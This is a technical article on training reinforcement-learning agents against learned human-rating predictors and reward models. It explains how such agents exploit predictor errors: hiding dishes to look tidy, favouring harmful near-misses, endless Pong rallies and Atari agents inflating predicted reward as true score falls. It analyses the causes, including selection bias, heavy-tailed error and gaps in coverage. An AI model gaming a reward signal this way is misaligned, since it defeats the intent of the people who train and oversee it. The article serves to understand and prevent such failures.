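# Training an agent to maximise predicted human ratings: how it exploits the predictor, and when it is safer than environment reward

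## From human ratings to an objective an agent maximises

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves its behaviour by acting and receiving numerical scores. The scores usually come from the task itself, like points in a game, or from a program that checks the result. For many tasks, nobody can write such a program, or the program leaves out something that matters, and since the early 2000s researchers have also used scores from people. People cannot watch every step of a training run that lasts millions of steps, so designers collect a limited number of human ratings, fit a model that predicts the rating a person would give, and have the agent choose whatever the model scores highest. This model, called a rating predictor or critic, always contains errors, and the difficulty with this approach is that the agent can exploit them by choosing actions the model rates too highly.

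### A robot in a kitchen

Suppose a household robot tidies a kitchen. At every step it is in some state, meaning all the information that bears on its next decision, including where it stands, what its camera shows and whether a plate is on the counter. It then takes an action, such as lifting the plate, wiping the counter or waiting. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

The environment reward is a score that the task or a program computes without human judgement during training. Here it might be one point whenever a sensor detects that an object has left the counter. A rating is a number a person gives the robot's behaviour, say from -1 for bad to +1 for good. The intended objective is what the owner wants, which is a clean kitchen with the plates unbroken and in the right cupboard.

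Neither the environment reward nor the human rating fully captures the intended objective. Sweeping the plates onto the floor clears the counter and earns every point of environment reward. Hiding dirty dishes in the oven may earn a +1 rating from an owner who looks only at the counter. Both are exploitation, which is behaviour that scores high on the objective the agent maximises and low on the intended one.

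Most agents look beyond the present step. If the rewards from now on are $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on, the usual aim is to maximise the return

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a point ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a point now. At $\gamma = 0$ only the present step counts, and the agent is myopic. The discount factor thus sets the agent's horizon, the number of future steps that carry any real weight in a choice.

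### The TAMER procedure

The clearest early version of the method is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They suppose that the trainer has an unstated function $H(s,a)$, the rating he or she would give to action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns an estimate, $\hat H$, and acts on it.

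Training begins when a human trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. When the trainer gives no rating, the model that predicts ratings is not updated, because the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped rating because they are satisfied.

A rating always arrives late, so the next job is to work out which action it was about. In the game Tetris, with less than one action per second, this is easy. Knox and Stone also used Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb out. There the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and one key press could refer to any of several actions. TAMER treats the trainer's delay as random, with a probability density $f$. A step that began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it receives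 the credit

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the trainer meant that step. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone spread $f$ evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, on the grounds that nobody reacts faster than 0.2. A 150-millisecond step that falls wholly inside that window gets a credit of 0.15/0.4, or 0.375.

With ratings attached to actions, what remains is ordinary supervised regression. Leaving the delay aside, suppose the trainer has given $N$ ratings so far, and rating $h_k$ was about action $a_k$ in state $s_k$. Fitting the model means choosing $\hat H$ to make the total squared error as small as possible:

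$$L(\hat H) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(h_k - \hat H(s_k,a_k)\right)^2$$

The 2009 version used a linear model. After each rating, it adjusted the model's weights slightly, in proportion to the gap between the rating and the prediction. Where the delay mattered, the model's input was the sum of the recent steps' features, each multiplied by its credit.

Finally the agent acts, by taking the action with the highest predicted rating:

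$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a')$$

Suppose the kitchen robot's model predicts 0.7 for lifting the plate, 0.2 for wiping around it and -0.4 for waiting, so the robot lifts the plate. If the owner keeps pressing "bad", the prediction for lifting eventually drops below 0.2, and the robot wipes instead. Knox and Stone found that this provided enough exploration for their tasks without random actions, though it relies on a trainer who knows about the better alternatives.

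The rule has no term for later steps, which makes TAMER myopic. Knox and Stone designed it this way because they expect the trainer to have already considered an action's consequences when rating it. This kind of rating is called approval. People give it before they see the results, based on how useful they expect the action to be.

In the experiments, Knox and Stone withheld the game score from the agents and used it only to grade them afterwards. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when one published learner trained on the game score was clearing 5. But after thousands of games, the best methods trained on the score cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than TAMER did. In Mountain Car, with nineteen trainers, TAMER was ahead of a well-tuned conventional learner for five episodes and about level with it afterwards. Ratings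 therefore sped up early learning but did not improve the best performance eventually reached. Because the trainers were told to aim for the game score, the results show that ratings can convey a goal somebody could already measure, which is an easier test than conveying a goal nobody can measure.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network so that the agent could work from raw images. Their loss for one pairing of an action with a rating is

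$$\ell = w\left[\hat H(s,a) - h\right]^2$$

where $w$ is the credit from before, now with the delay spread evenly over 0.2 to 4 seconds. Two additions made this workable with little human time. A separate network, which the researchers trained beforehand without any ratings, compressed two game screens of 160 by 160 pixels into 100 numbers. And the agent stored every rating and went on learning from the store between key presses.

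Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, giving on the order of 1,000 ratings each. After seven minutes the agents' average score had passed that of their trainers, and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did. Linear TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. Two standard deep learning agents trained on the game score also failed in the same 15 minutes, and Warnell and colleagues note that such methods fail at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because points are so rare. The experiment shows that people can recognise good play that they cannot produce, although it covers only one game, which has four actions and suits human feedback unusually well.

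### How a rating predictor differs from a value function

Reinforcement learning has an older use of the word "critic". In an actor-critic method, as Poole and Lee (2021) set it out in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, an actor learns the policy while a critic learns a value function $V(s)$, an estimate of the return to expect from state $s$. It learns by shrinking the temporal-difference error

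$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which compares the estimate for one state with the reward that followed plus the estimate for the next state. The target is therefore part environment reward and part the model's own guess. A rating predictor has a simpler target, namely the number a person gave.

This changes how mistakes get corrected. If a value function overestimates a state and the agent goes there, the lower-than-expected reward brings the estimate down without human involvement. But only another human rating can correct a rating predictor that overestimates an action.

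An agent can maximise predicted ratings and environment reward together. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) trained a value function $Q$ on environment reward and a separate predictor $\hat H$ on human ratings, and had the agent maximise a weighted sum of the two. The weight on $\hat H$ shrank towards zero over time, so human judgement guided early exploration and environment reward determined the final policy. Plain TAMER has no environment reward to fall back on, because the predicted rating replaces it entirely. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classes it as reward replacement.

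### Ratings and comparisons

The most widely used learned scorers today are the reward models that developers use to train language models. A reward model is any learned scorer that serves as a training signal, and it often rests on comparisons between two outputs instead of single ratings. The template comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. Their model $\hat r$ gives each step a reward, and the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

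$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r_1}{\exp \sum \hat r_1 + \exp \sum \hat r_2}$$

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. Training minimises the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns lower probability to the choice the person made. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the total predicted reward over time, where TAMER would take the best single action.

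That formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every step doesn't change the probability when the clips are equally long. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to average zero. A rating predictor does have a meaningful zero. If every action open to the kitchen robot has a predicted rating below zero, the owner would probably dislike all of them. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a person who sees two poor behaviours can call them equal but cannot call them both poor, and that each choice conveys a single bit.

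Ratings lose information in a different way, because the scale is coarse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both five-point ratings and comparisons for the same language-model responses. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, people still consistently preferred one response.

A predictor can also be fitted to ratings in several ways. Classification treats each rating as a separate category, so predicting 1 when the human gave a 4 is no worse an error than predicting 3. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer regression, which penalises the larger miss more. Kharyal and colleagues require only that predicted scores rank behaviours in the same order as the ratings. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues trained agents on simulated ratings from 1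 to 10, fitted with squared error, and on simulated comparisons, fitted with cross-entropy. Both could produce competent agents, though in some environments every type of feedback fell well short of the true reward.

The data format seems to matter little for accuracy. Wang and colleagues fitted the same 70-billion-parameter model to each kind of data and tested how often it ranked the better of two responses higher. Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best Bradley-Terry variant that started from scratch scored 92.7. Training the regression model further on comparisons raised its score to 93.7. But a ranking test cannot show whether the zero point is right or what happens once a policy starts to maximise the score.

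Much of the evidence on that last question comes from language models. It is relevant to rating predictors because in both cases people judge a finite sample, a model generalises from it, and a policy then searches for whatever the model scores highest. The model's mistakes on unfamiliar outputs are a problem whether people rated outputs or compared pairs of them.

The severity of the problem may differ between settings. The Bowling agent chose among four actions, while a language model chooses among an astronomical number of possible texts, so it has far more chances to find one that the scorer overrates. But developers often limit the search, either by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the one it started as, or by skipping training and using best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. A TAMER trainer keeps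 rating as the policy changes, whereas many language-model reward models stay frozen. A robot's action also changes the states it meets next, so one overrated action can lead to a series of situations nobody has rated. The symptoms can differ too. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies against learned visual scorers and found that task success rose alongside one particular failure, whereas language-model studies typically find that true quality falls.

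### Three sources of failure

A later paper, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), separates the learning objective, which the agent maximises, from the task objective, which the trainer ultimately uses to judge the agent. It reports many agents that did well on one and badly on the other. When the agent maximises predicted ratings, the two objectives can diverge in three places.

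**The predictor misjudges the rating.** The owner would give -1 to stacking wet plates on the toaster, but the model predicts +0.6 because nobody rated anything near the toaster. This is a lack of coverage, meaning that the rated data do not include the states and actions that the trained policy reaches. Errors that affect only the size of the predicted ratings can be harmless. Knox and Stone pointed out in 2009 that an agent that always takes the top-scoring action behaves correctly so long as $\hat H$ ranks the actions in each state as $H$ does.

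**The owner misjudges the behaviour.** The owner sees a clear counter but not the dishes in the oven, and gives +1. A perfect predictor would only make the robot hide dishes more reliably. More ratings from the same owner standing in the same spot would not help either.

**The agent misreads what a rating means.** *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways algorithms interpret ratings. Some treat a rating as a reward to add up over time. TAMER treats it as a value, which already includes the action's later consequences. Others treat it as an advantage, meaning how much better the action was than what the agent normally does. Suppose the owner gives +1 the first time the robot rinses a plate before stacking it, and only +0.1 once rinsing has become routine. If the ratings are advantages, this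 drop is expected, because rinsing is no longer an improvement on what the robot normally does. But a TAMER agent lowers its prediction for rinsing, and may switch to a worse action that last earned 0.3. Silence is just as ambiguous. The paper cites an experiment in which trainers' silence meant approval or disapproval depending on their instructions. It also cites tests with synthetic feedback in which convergence depended critically on the algorithm's interpretation matching the feedback.

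Asking the owner to rate the bad behaviour helps tell these apart. If the owner gives the toaster a -1, the predictor is faulty. If the owner gives the hidden dishes a +1 but would be appalled to open the oven, the rating is faulty. Both checks can miss a misreading, because the agent may derive the wrong policy from predictions that all match their ratings.

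## How maximising a prediction turns its errors into behaviour

Suppose the owner's ratings are exactly right, but the predictor's estimates of them are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the kitchen robot picked its actions at random, these errors would roughly cancel over a day's work. But it picks the action with the highest prediction, and an action can rank first because it is good or because the predictor overrates it. The predictor therefore tends to overrate the chosen actions, even when its errors across all actions average zero.

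### Why the chosen action falls short of its prediction

Suppose the owner would rate each of three actions at zero, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is zero on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the predictor overrates the robot's choice by 0.85 on average. This overestimate grows with the number of actions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the effect for decision analysts, who rank options by estimated value and take the top one. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

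Real actions differ in quality, which softens the effect. Measure true ratings $R$ on a scale where they average 0 and have a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and let the prediction be $P = R + E$, where $E$ is an independent error with a spread of 0.5. If both are normally distributed, the expected true rating of an action with prediction $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid P = p] = \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 0.5^2}\,p = 0.8\,p$$

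An action with a predicted rating of 3 has an expected true rating of 2.4 and an expected error of 0.6, because actions worth slightly less than 3 are much more common than actions worth 3, and the predictor overestimates some of them. At a prediction of 4, the expected true rating is 3.2 and the expected error is 0.8. Choosing actions with higher predictions therefore increases the expected error, but it still helps because the expected true rating rises four times as much.

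Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which here multiplies every prediction by 0.8. This corrects the estimate of what the robot will achieve, but the robot still picks the same action because the ranking is unchanged. The adjustment changes the choice only when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose one action has a prediction of 3 with an error spread of 0.5, and another has a prediction of 3.5 with an error spread of 1.5, because people have rated few actions like it. Their expected true ratings are 2.4 and about 1.1. An agent that follows the raw predictions chooses the second action, though its expected rating is lower, and in general it tends to favour actions for which there are few similar ratings. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomised experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate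 the winner's value or to limit the loss from a wrong choice.

Regression with plenty of data does some of this shrinking by itself, because the squared-error loss is lowest when the model outputs the average rating of the actions it cannot tell apart. But this makes the predictions right on average only for the mix of actions that people rated, and the policy takes a different mix once training has changed it.

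### When harder selection stops helping

The rule that 80% of the predicted gain is real depends on the errors being normally distributed and unrelated to the true rating, but they are often related to it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward models for language models come to overrate an authoritative tone or neat formatting, because people often approved of responses with these features. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where such surface features can dominate the score.

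An error like this is systematic, so every output with the feature gets the same undeserved bonus, and the agent can learn to produce the feature reliably. If the kitchen predictor adds 0.5 for any counter that looks empty, hiding the dishes gets a higher predicted rating than washing them whenever the true rating for washing is higher by less than 0.5.

Errors can limit what selection achieves even if they average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The predictor makes large errors, averaging zero, on middling actions, whose true value is between -1 and 1, and is exactly right about all others. An extremely high score therefore almost always belongs to a middling action with a large error. The paper says the expected true value approaches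 0 as selection becomes extreme. Working through the example gives 1 instead, because the best middling actions need the smallest errors to reach a given score. In either case, the expected true value levels off as the score increases, whereas it would rise without limit if errors of similar size were independent of true value.

Rare, very large errors do more damage. In this example, the errors are again normal with a spread of 0.5, but one action in 10,000, regardless of its quality, also has an extra error of +8. Among actions predicted above 3, about 3% have this extra error, and the average true rating is 2.6. Among actions predicted above 6, nearly all have it, and the average true rating is below 0.1, hardly better than choosing at random. The extra errors raise the predictor's mean squared error only from 0.25 to about 0.256, which few developers would notice.

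Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. Let the score be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an independent error, and suppose the agent picks at random among actions that score above a threshold. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value falls back to the average over all actions as the threshold rises. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

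How heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's matters more than the size of a typical error. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and eventually harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

### How a KL penalty reweights outcomes

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) presents the average score minus a KL penalty as the usual objective for language models. This objective has an exact solution, which shows how a behaviour's score affects how often the model produces it.

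Let outcome $i$ have probability $p_i$ under the starting policy and score $s_i$ from the predictor, and let $q_i$ be its probability under the new policy. The objective is

$$J(q) = \sum_i q_i s_i - \beta \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The first sum is the average score. The second is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ is the price of each unit of it, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation. The probabilities must add up to 1, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero gives

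$$s_i - \beta\left(\ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

and solving for $q_i$ gives

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{s_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p_j\, e^{s_j/\beta}$$

Since $J$ is concave, this is the maximum. The best policy multiplies each outcome's starting probability by $e^{s_i/\beta}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Say the kitchen robot is putting a plate away. It succeeds in 20% of attempts, and the predictor scores these at 0.9. In another 10%, it leaves the plate leaning against the inside of the cupboard door, where it will fall on whoever opens the door next. This harmful near-miss looks much like success on camera and scores 0.8. In the remaining 70%, the robot simply fails, leaving the plate on the counter, and scores 0.1.

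At $\beta = 0.2$ the three multipliers are $e^{4.5} \approx 90$, $e^{4} \approx 54.6$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 18.0, 5.46 and 1.15. Dividing each by their total, 24.6, shows that success rises to 73%, the near-miss rises to 22% and plain failure falls to 5%. The near-miss, which is the harmful outcome, has more than doubled even though the predictor ranks all three outcomes correctly, and the success rate alone would not reveal this.

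At $\beta = 0.05$, the gap of 0.1 between success and near-miss has a much larger effect. Success reaches 94% and the near-miss drops to 6%, below where it started.

Now the predictor scores the near-miss at 0.95, just above its score for success, and everything else stays the same. The table gives the percentage of attempts that end in each outcome.

| Strength of the penalty | Success, near-miss at 0.8 | Near-miss at 0.8 | Success, near-miss at 0.95 | Near-miss at 0.95 |
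|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| β = 1 | 33 | 15 | 32 | 17 |
| β = 0.2 | 73 | 22 | 59 | 38 |
| β = 0.05 | 94 | 6 | 42 | 58 |
| β = 0.02 | over 99 | under 1 | 14 | 86 |

With the wrong ranking, success peaks at about 59% and then falls as optimisation gets stronger. With the right ranking, the near-miss peaks at about 23%, near $\beta = 0.25$, and then disappears. Gentle optimisation is therefore safer if the harmful outcome has the top score, but if the ranking is right, stopping early can leave the policy at its most harmful.

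The derivative of $\ln q_i$ with respect to $1/\beta$ explains the turning points. It equals

$$s_i - \sum_j q_j s_j$$

so an outcome becomes more common, as optimisation strengthens, for as long as its score is above the policy's current average. The starting average in the example is 0.33. A near-miss at 0.8 is far above that, and it keeps gaining until the average itself reaches 0.8. Luo and colleagues derive this condition for the start of training, and their robot experiments support it.

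The example gives every near-miss the same score, which understates how much the predictor's errors can affect behaviour. If half of the near-misses scored 0.6 and half scored 1.0, the average would still be 0.8, but at $\beta = 0.05$ near-misses would make up 65% of attempts instead of 6%, because the exponential heavily favours the overrated half. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores within a class of outcomes matter far more than the class's average.

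A bad output can also be very rare before optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a generator that produces a good output 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a worse one 2%. The score mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature, and the worst output scores highest. Across the ordinary outputs, the score still tracks acceptability, since the good output outscores the mediocre one. But strong reweighting towards high scores moves probability onto the 2% case.

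### Why the penalty fails when errors have heavy tails

An agent can exploit a rare, wildly overrated output despite a KL penalty. Making the output common would add a lot of KL, but if its score is large enough, the agent can raise its average score just as well by producing it once in a thousand attempts.

Suppose the score under the starting policy has a heavy tail, exceeding $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x$ above 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion attempts. A policy that produces them once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1.5. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.013 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Producing scores above a million once in a million attempts gives the same gain with a divergence below 0.00003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of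 1, reaching 1,000 once in a thousand attempts would require a divergence of about 500 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed score with a finite average, a policy can reach any average score you name while staying as close to the starting policy as you like. If the heavy tail comes from error and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy is no better in true value than the starting policy, because nearly all its behaviour is unchanged. In the reweighting formula, $Z$ is infinite for every positive $\beta$, so there is no best policy, however large the penalty's weight.

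That proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues add that training may not find them, depending on how the training algorithm moves. They think a fixed cap on KL, which some developers use, would probably end badly under heavy-tailed error. Once the average score is large, a policy at the cap gains more from making its hacks more extreme, at the expense of the quality of its ordinary responses, than from making the hacks less frequent.

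Measuring distance with Rényi divergence instead of KL can help, because it penalises a policy more for enormously multiplying the probability of a few outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that capping Rényi divergence limits how far the score can inflate, for a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws like $x^{-3}$. For the same class, they show that best-of-$n$ raises the average score by only a power of $\log n$. Best-of-$n$ is safe here because drawing $n$ candidates can multiply the probability of any one output by at most $n$.

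In their experiment, they trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters against an even smaller reward model, and used a stronger reward model, which took no part in training, as a stand-in for true quality. In some runs they raised the size of each training score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This kept the order of all outputs the same but made extreme scores much more extreme. In these runs, the stronger model's score rose at first under a KL penalty, then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under Rényi penalties it mostly rose and levelled off. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action would have behaved the same whichever version of the scores it used, so Knox and Stone's point that only the ranking matters does not apply to training with a penalty.

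The evidence so far suggests that most real predictors don't have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on tens of thousands of sequences. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, but one test that used random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026. They did not search the whole space, so a better search might find sequences that are easier to exploit.

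Human ratings also usually have a bounded scale, such as -1 to +1, and a developer can rule out heavy tails by clipping the predictor's output to it. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can distort an objective whose extremes are real, such as a stock trader's profit, but this matters less for a predictor of ratings that were already bounded. Clipping would not have changed the score of the plate against the cupboard door, because 0.95 is within the scale. In theory, optimisation keeps improving true quality when tails are light and errors are independent, but in practice quality often starts to fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true quality are related, which makes systematic error a more pressing problem than heavy tails for rating predictors.

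### Early demonstrations in Atari games

Two early experiments produced this kind of failure without any human mistakes. In both, a program answered the comparison questions using the game's real score, so a bad result had to come from the predictor or the training.

Christiano and colleagues normally kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, at a falling rate. On the table-tennis game Pong, 3,300 comparisons brought the agent close to one trained on the real score. When they instead gathered about 5,000 comparisons at the start and none afterwards, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

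Their explanation is that the situations an agent meets change as it learns, so a predictor fitted only to early play captures just part of the real reward. A beginner at Pong misses the ball constantly and rarely gets it past the opponent, so the predictor probably learned more from the early clips about losing points than about winning them. If so, its main error was to underestimate the reward for winning a point, which left the agent with no reason to end the rally.

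Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained agents in the usual way for 50 million steps, starting from recordings of an expert player and collecting 6,800 comparisons. The comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. For each game, they then froze the predictor from the best run and trained a new agent from scratch to maximise its predictions.

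Training new agents with a finished predictor didn't help significantly in any game, although it should be easier than learning from one that is still half-trained. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which demand a lot of exploration, the new agents did much worse than the originals. During training, the predicted reward climbed steeply while the true score plummeted.

The original agents trained while the same predictors were still being updated, and they showed no lasting failure of this kind. When one of them began to exploit a loophole, clips of the new behaviour soon appeared among the comparisons, and the next update lowered that behaviour's predicted reward. A frozen predictor received no such correction, so the agent kept using the loophole. Even with updates, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the true score fall temporarily as the predicted reward rose, particularly when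 they added mistakes to the comparisons.

The result has limits, since the frozen predictor did much less damage in the other six games and the published curves of predicted against true reward show only one run per game. The predictors were also small networks that saw only the screen. Even so, when Ibarz and colleagues added up rewards over 1,000 steps of the successful agents' play, predicted and true reward agreed reasonably well in most games. The match was looser over 25 steps, and they think the agents exploited rewards that the predictor gave at slightly the wrong moment. An agent could, for example, keep returning to the instant just before a point without ever scoring it.

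## Testing whether the predictor is accurate enough to optimise

Before training an agent, a developer would like to know whether it will exploit the predictor, as new agents exploited frozen predictors in Atari. The usual test is to set some human ratings aside and measure the predictor's average error on them. That average depends on which actions people rated, and training changes which actions the agent takes, so the test can miss errors that the trained agent would exploit.

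### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose a kitchen robot's owner rates its actions from 0 to 10. The predictor correctly gives a 7 to putting the plate in the cupboard, but it gives an 8 to balancing the plate on the kettle, which deserves a 3. If one rating in 1,000 concerns the kettle and every other prediction is right, this 5-point mistake adds only 0.005 to the average error. But the robot takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so it balances the plate on the kettle every time. Testing the predictor on 1,000 held-out ratings may not reveal the problem, because there is a 37% chance that none of them concern the kettle.

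The robot loses 4 points at each step compared with the best action. This loss is its regret. To relate regret to average error, let $D(a)$ be the share of the ratings that concern action $a$. The average absolute error is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_a D(a)\,\left|\hat H(a) - H(a)\right|$$

Let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the one the robot chooses. The predictor scores $\hat a$ at least as high as $a^*$, so the regret cannot exceed the two errors added together:

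$$H(a^*) - H(\hat a) \;\le\; \left|\hat H(a^*) - H(a^*)\right| + \left|\hat H(\hat a) - H(\hat a)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

where $p$ is the smallest share that any action has in the data. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $p = 0.001$ the limit is 5 points, close to the 4 that the robot loses. If three actions had each supplied a third of the ratings, the same average error would have guaranteed a regret of at most 0.015.

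A low average error guarantees low regret when every action has a known minimum share of the data and the error is small compared with that share. Without such a minimum, no average error above zero guarantees low regret, because the predictor could badly misjudge an action so rare that it barely affects the average. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) studies how a predictor with low error can still lead to high regret after optimisation, and Luo and colleagues cite it for this point.

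### What coverage measures

A language model has so many possible responses that almost every one has a negligible share of the data, which makes the limit $\varepsilon/p$ useless. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a measure of coverage that averages over behaviour instead. Suppose the predictor's error is measured on outputs of the starting policy $\pi_0$. For another policy $\pi$, the coverage coefficient is

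$$C = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}$$

It equals 1 when the two policies are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ concentrates on actions that $\pi_0$ rarely takes, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error that $\pi$ meets is at most

$$\sqrt{C \times \text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the predictor's mean squared error on the starting policy's behaviour. If the starting policy balances the plate on the kettle once in 1,000 actions, a robot that always does so has $C = 1{,}000$. The single mistake of 5 points gives an MSE of 25/1,000, or 0.025. The limit is then $\sqrt{25} = 5$, exactly the error that the robot meets.

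How often the starting policy produces good responses matters too. Huang and colleagues prove that, for every method that uses the predictor to choose among outputs drawn from the starting policy, there is a case in which the method falls short of a good policy by at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C \times \text{MSE}}$, where $C$ now describes the good policy and is at least 16. Suppose the good policy always gives a response that the starting policy produces once in 100 attempts, and the predictor's root mean squared error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst-case shortfall is then at least 0.125. Making the good response four times as common or halving the root mean squared error would halve this lower bound.

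*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) notes that a reward model fitted only to the behaviour of poor policies may not rate a good one highly. The Pong predictor fitted only to early play probably had this weakness.

When an agent's actions affect which states it reaches next, the data must cover states as well as actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that limiting the shift in visited states and actions improved the true reward in all its test environments, whereas limits on action probabilities alone were hard to tune in some of them. A policy that stays near its starting point needs less coverage, because the data only have to cover nearby policies. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) calls this local coverage, as opposed to global coverage of every possible policy. However, Kwa and colleagues' results on heavy-tailed errors showed that staying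 close in KL divergence is not always enough.

### How well accuracy predicts the result of training

These are worst-case results, and a more accurate predictor often does produce a better policy. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots on three tasks using reward models that score a video from 1 to 5. Reward models with lower average error on held-out videos tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The paper also trained a real robot arm to open a drawer, which it managed in 10% of attempts before training. Its success rate rose to 80% with the paper's own reward model, which had an average error of 0.67 on the paper's benchmark, and to 45% with a general robotics model, which had an average error of 0.91. With rewards from a person, it rose to 90%.

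The simulated comparison covered a wide range of accuracy because it included an off-the-shelf model and half-trained versions of the reward model. Lee and colleagues reported only success rates, which cannot show whether one kind of failure became more common.

The link between accuracy and improvement is weaker among finished reward models for language models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The usual accuracy measure, how often a reward model scores the better response highest, poorly predicted how much the language model improved. They then stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error if the worse responses all scored below the language model's current average, because training rarely moves probability towards such responses.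 The new measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Shang and colleagues' theory also qualifies the kettle example. An agent that compares the predictions for all its actions, as TAMER does, takes an overrated action immediately. Language models usually learn by policy gradient, which raises the probability of an output in proportion to how often the policy already produces it and how far its score exceeds the policy's average. Shang and colleagues prove that if an output is rare enough at the start, a wrong score for it has almost no effect within a given training time. With policy gradient, then, the first errors to look for are high scores for bad behaviour that the starting policy already produces fairly often.

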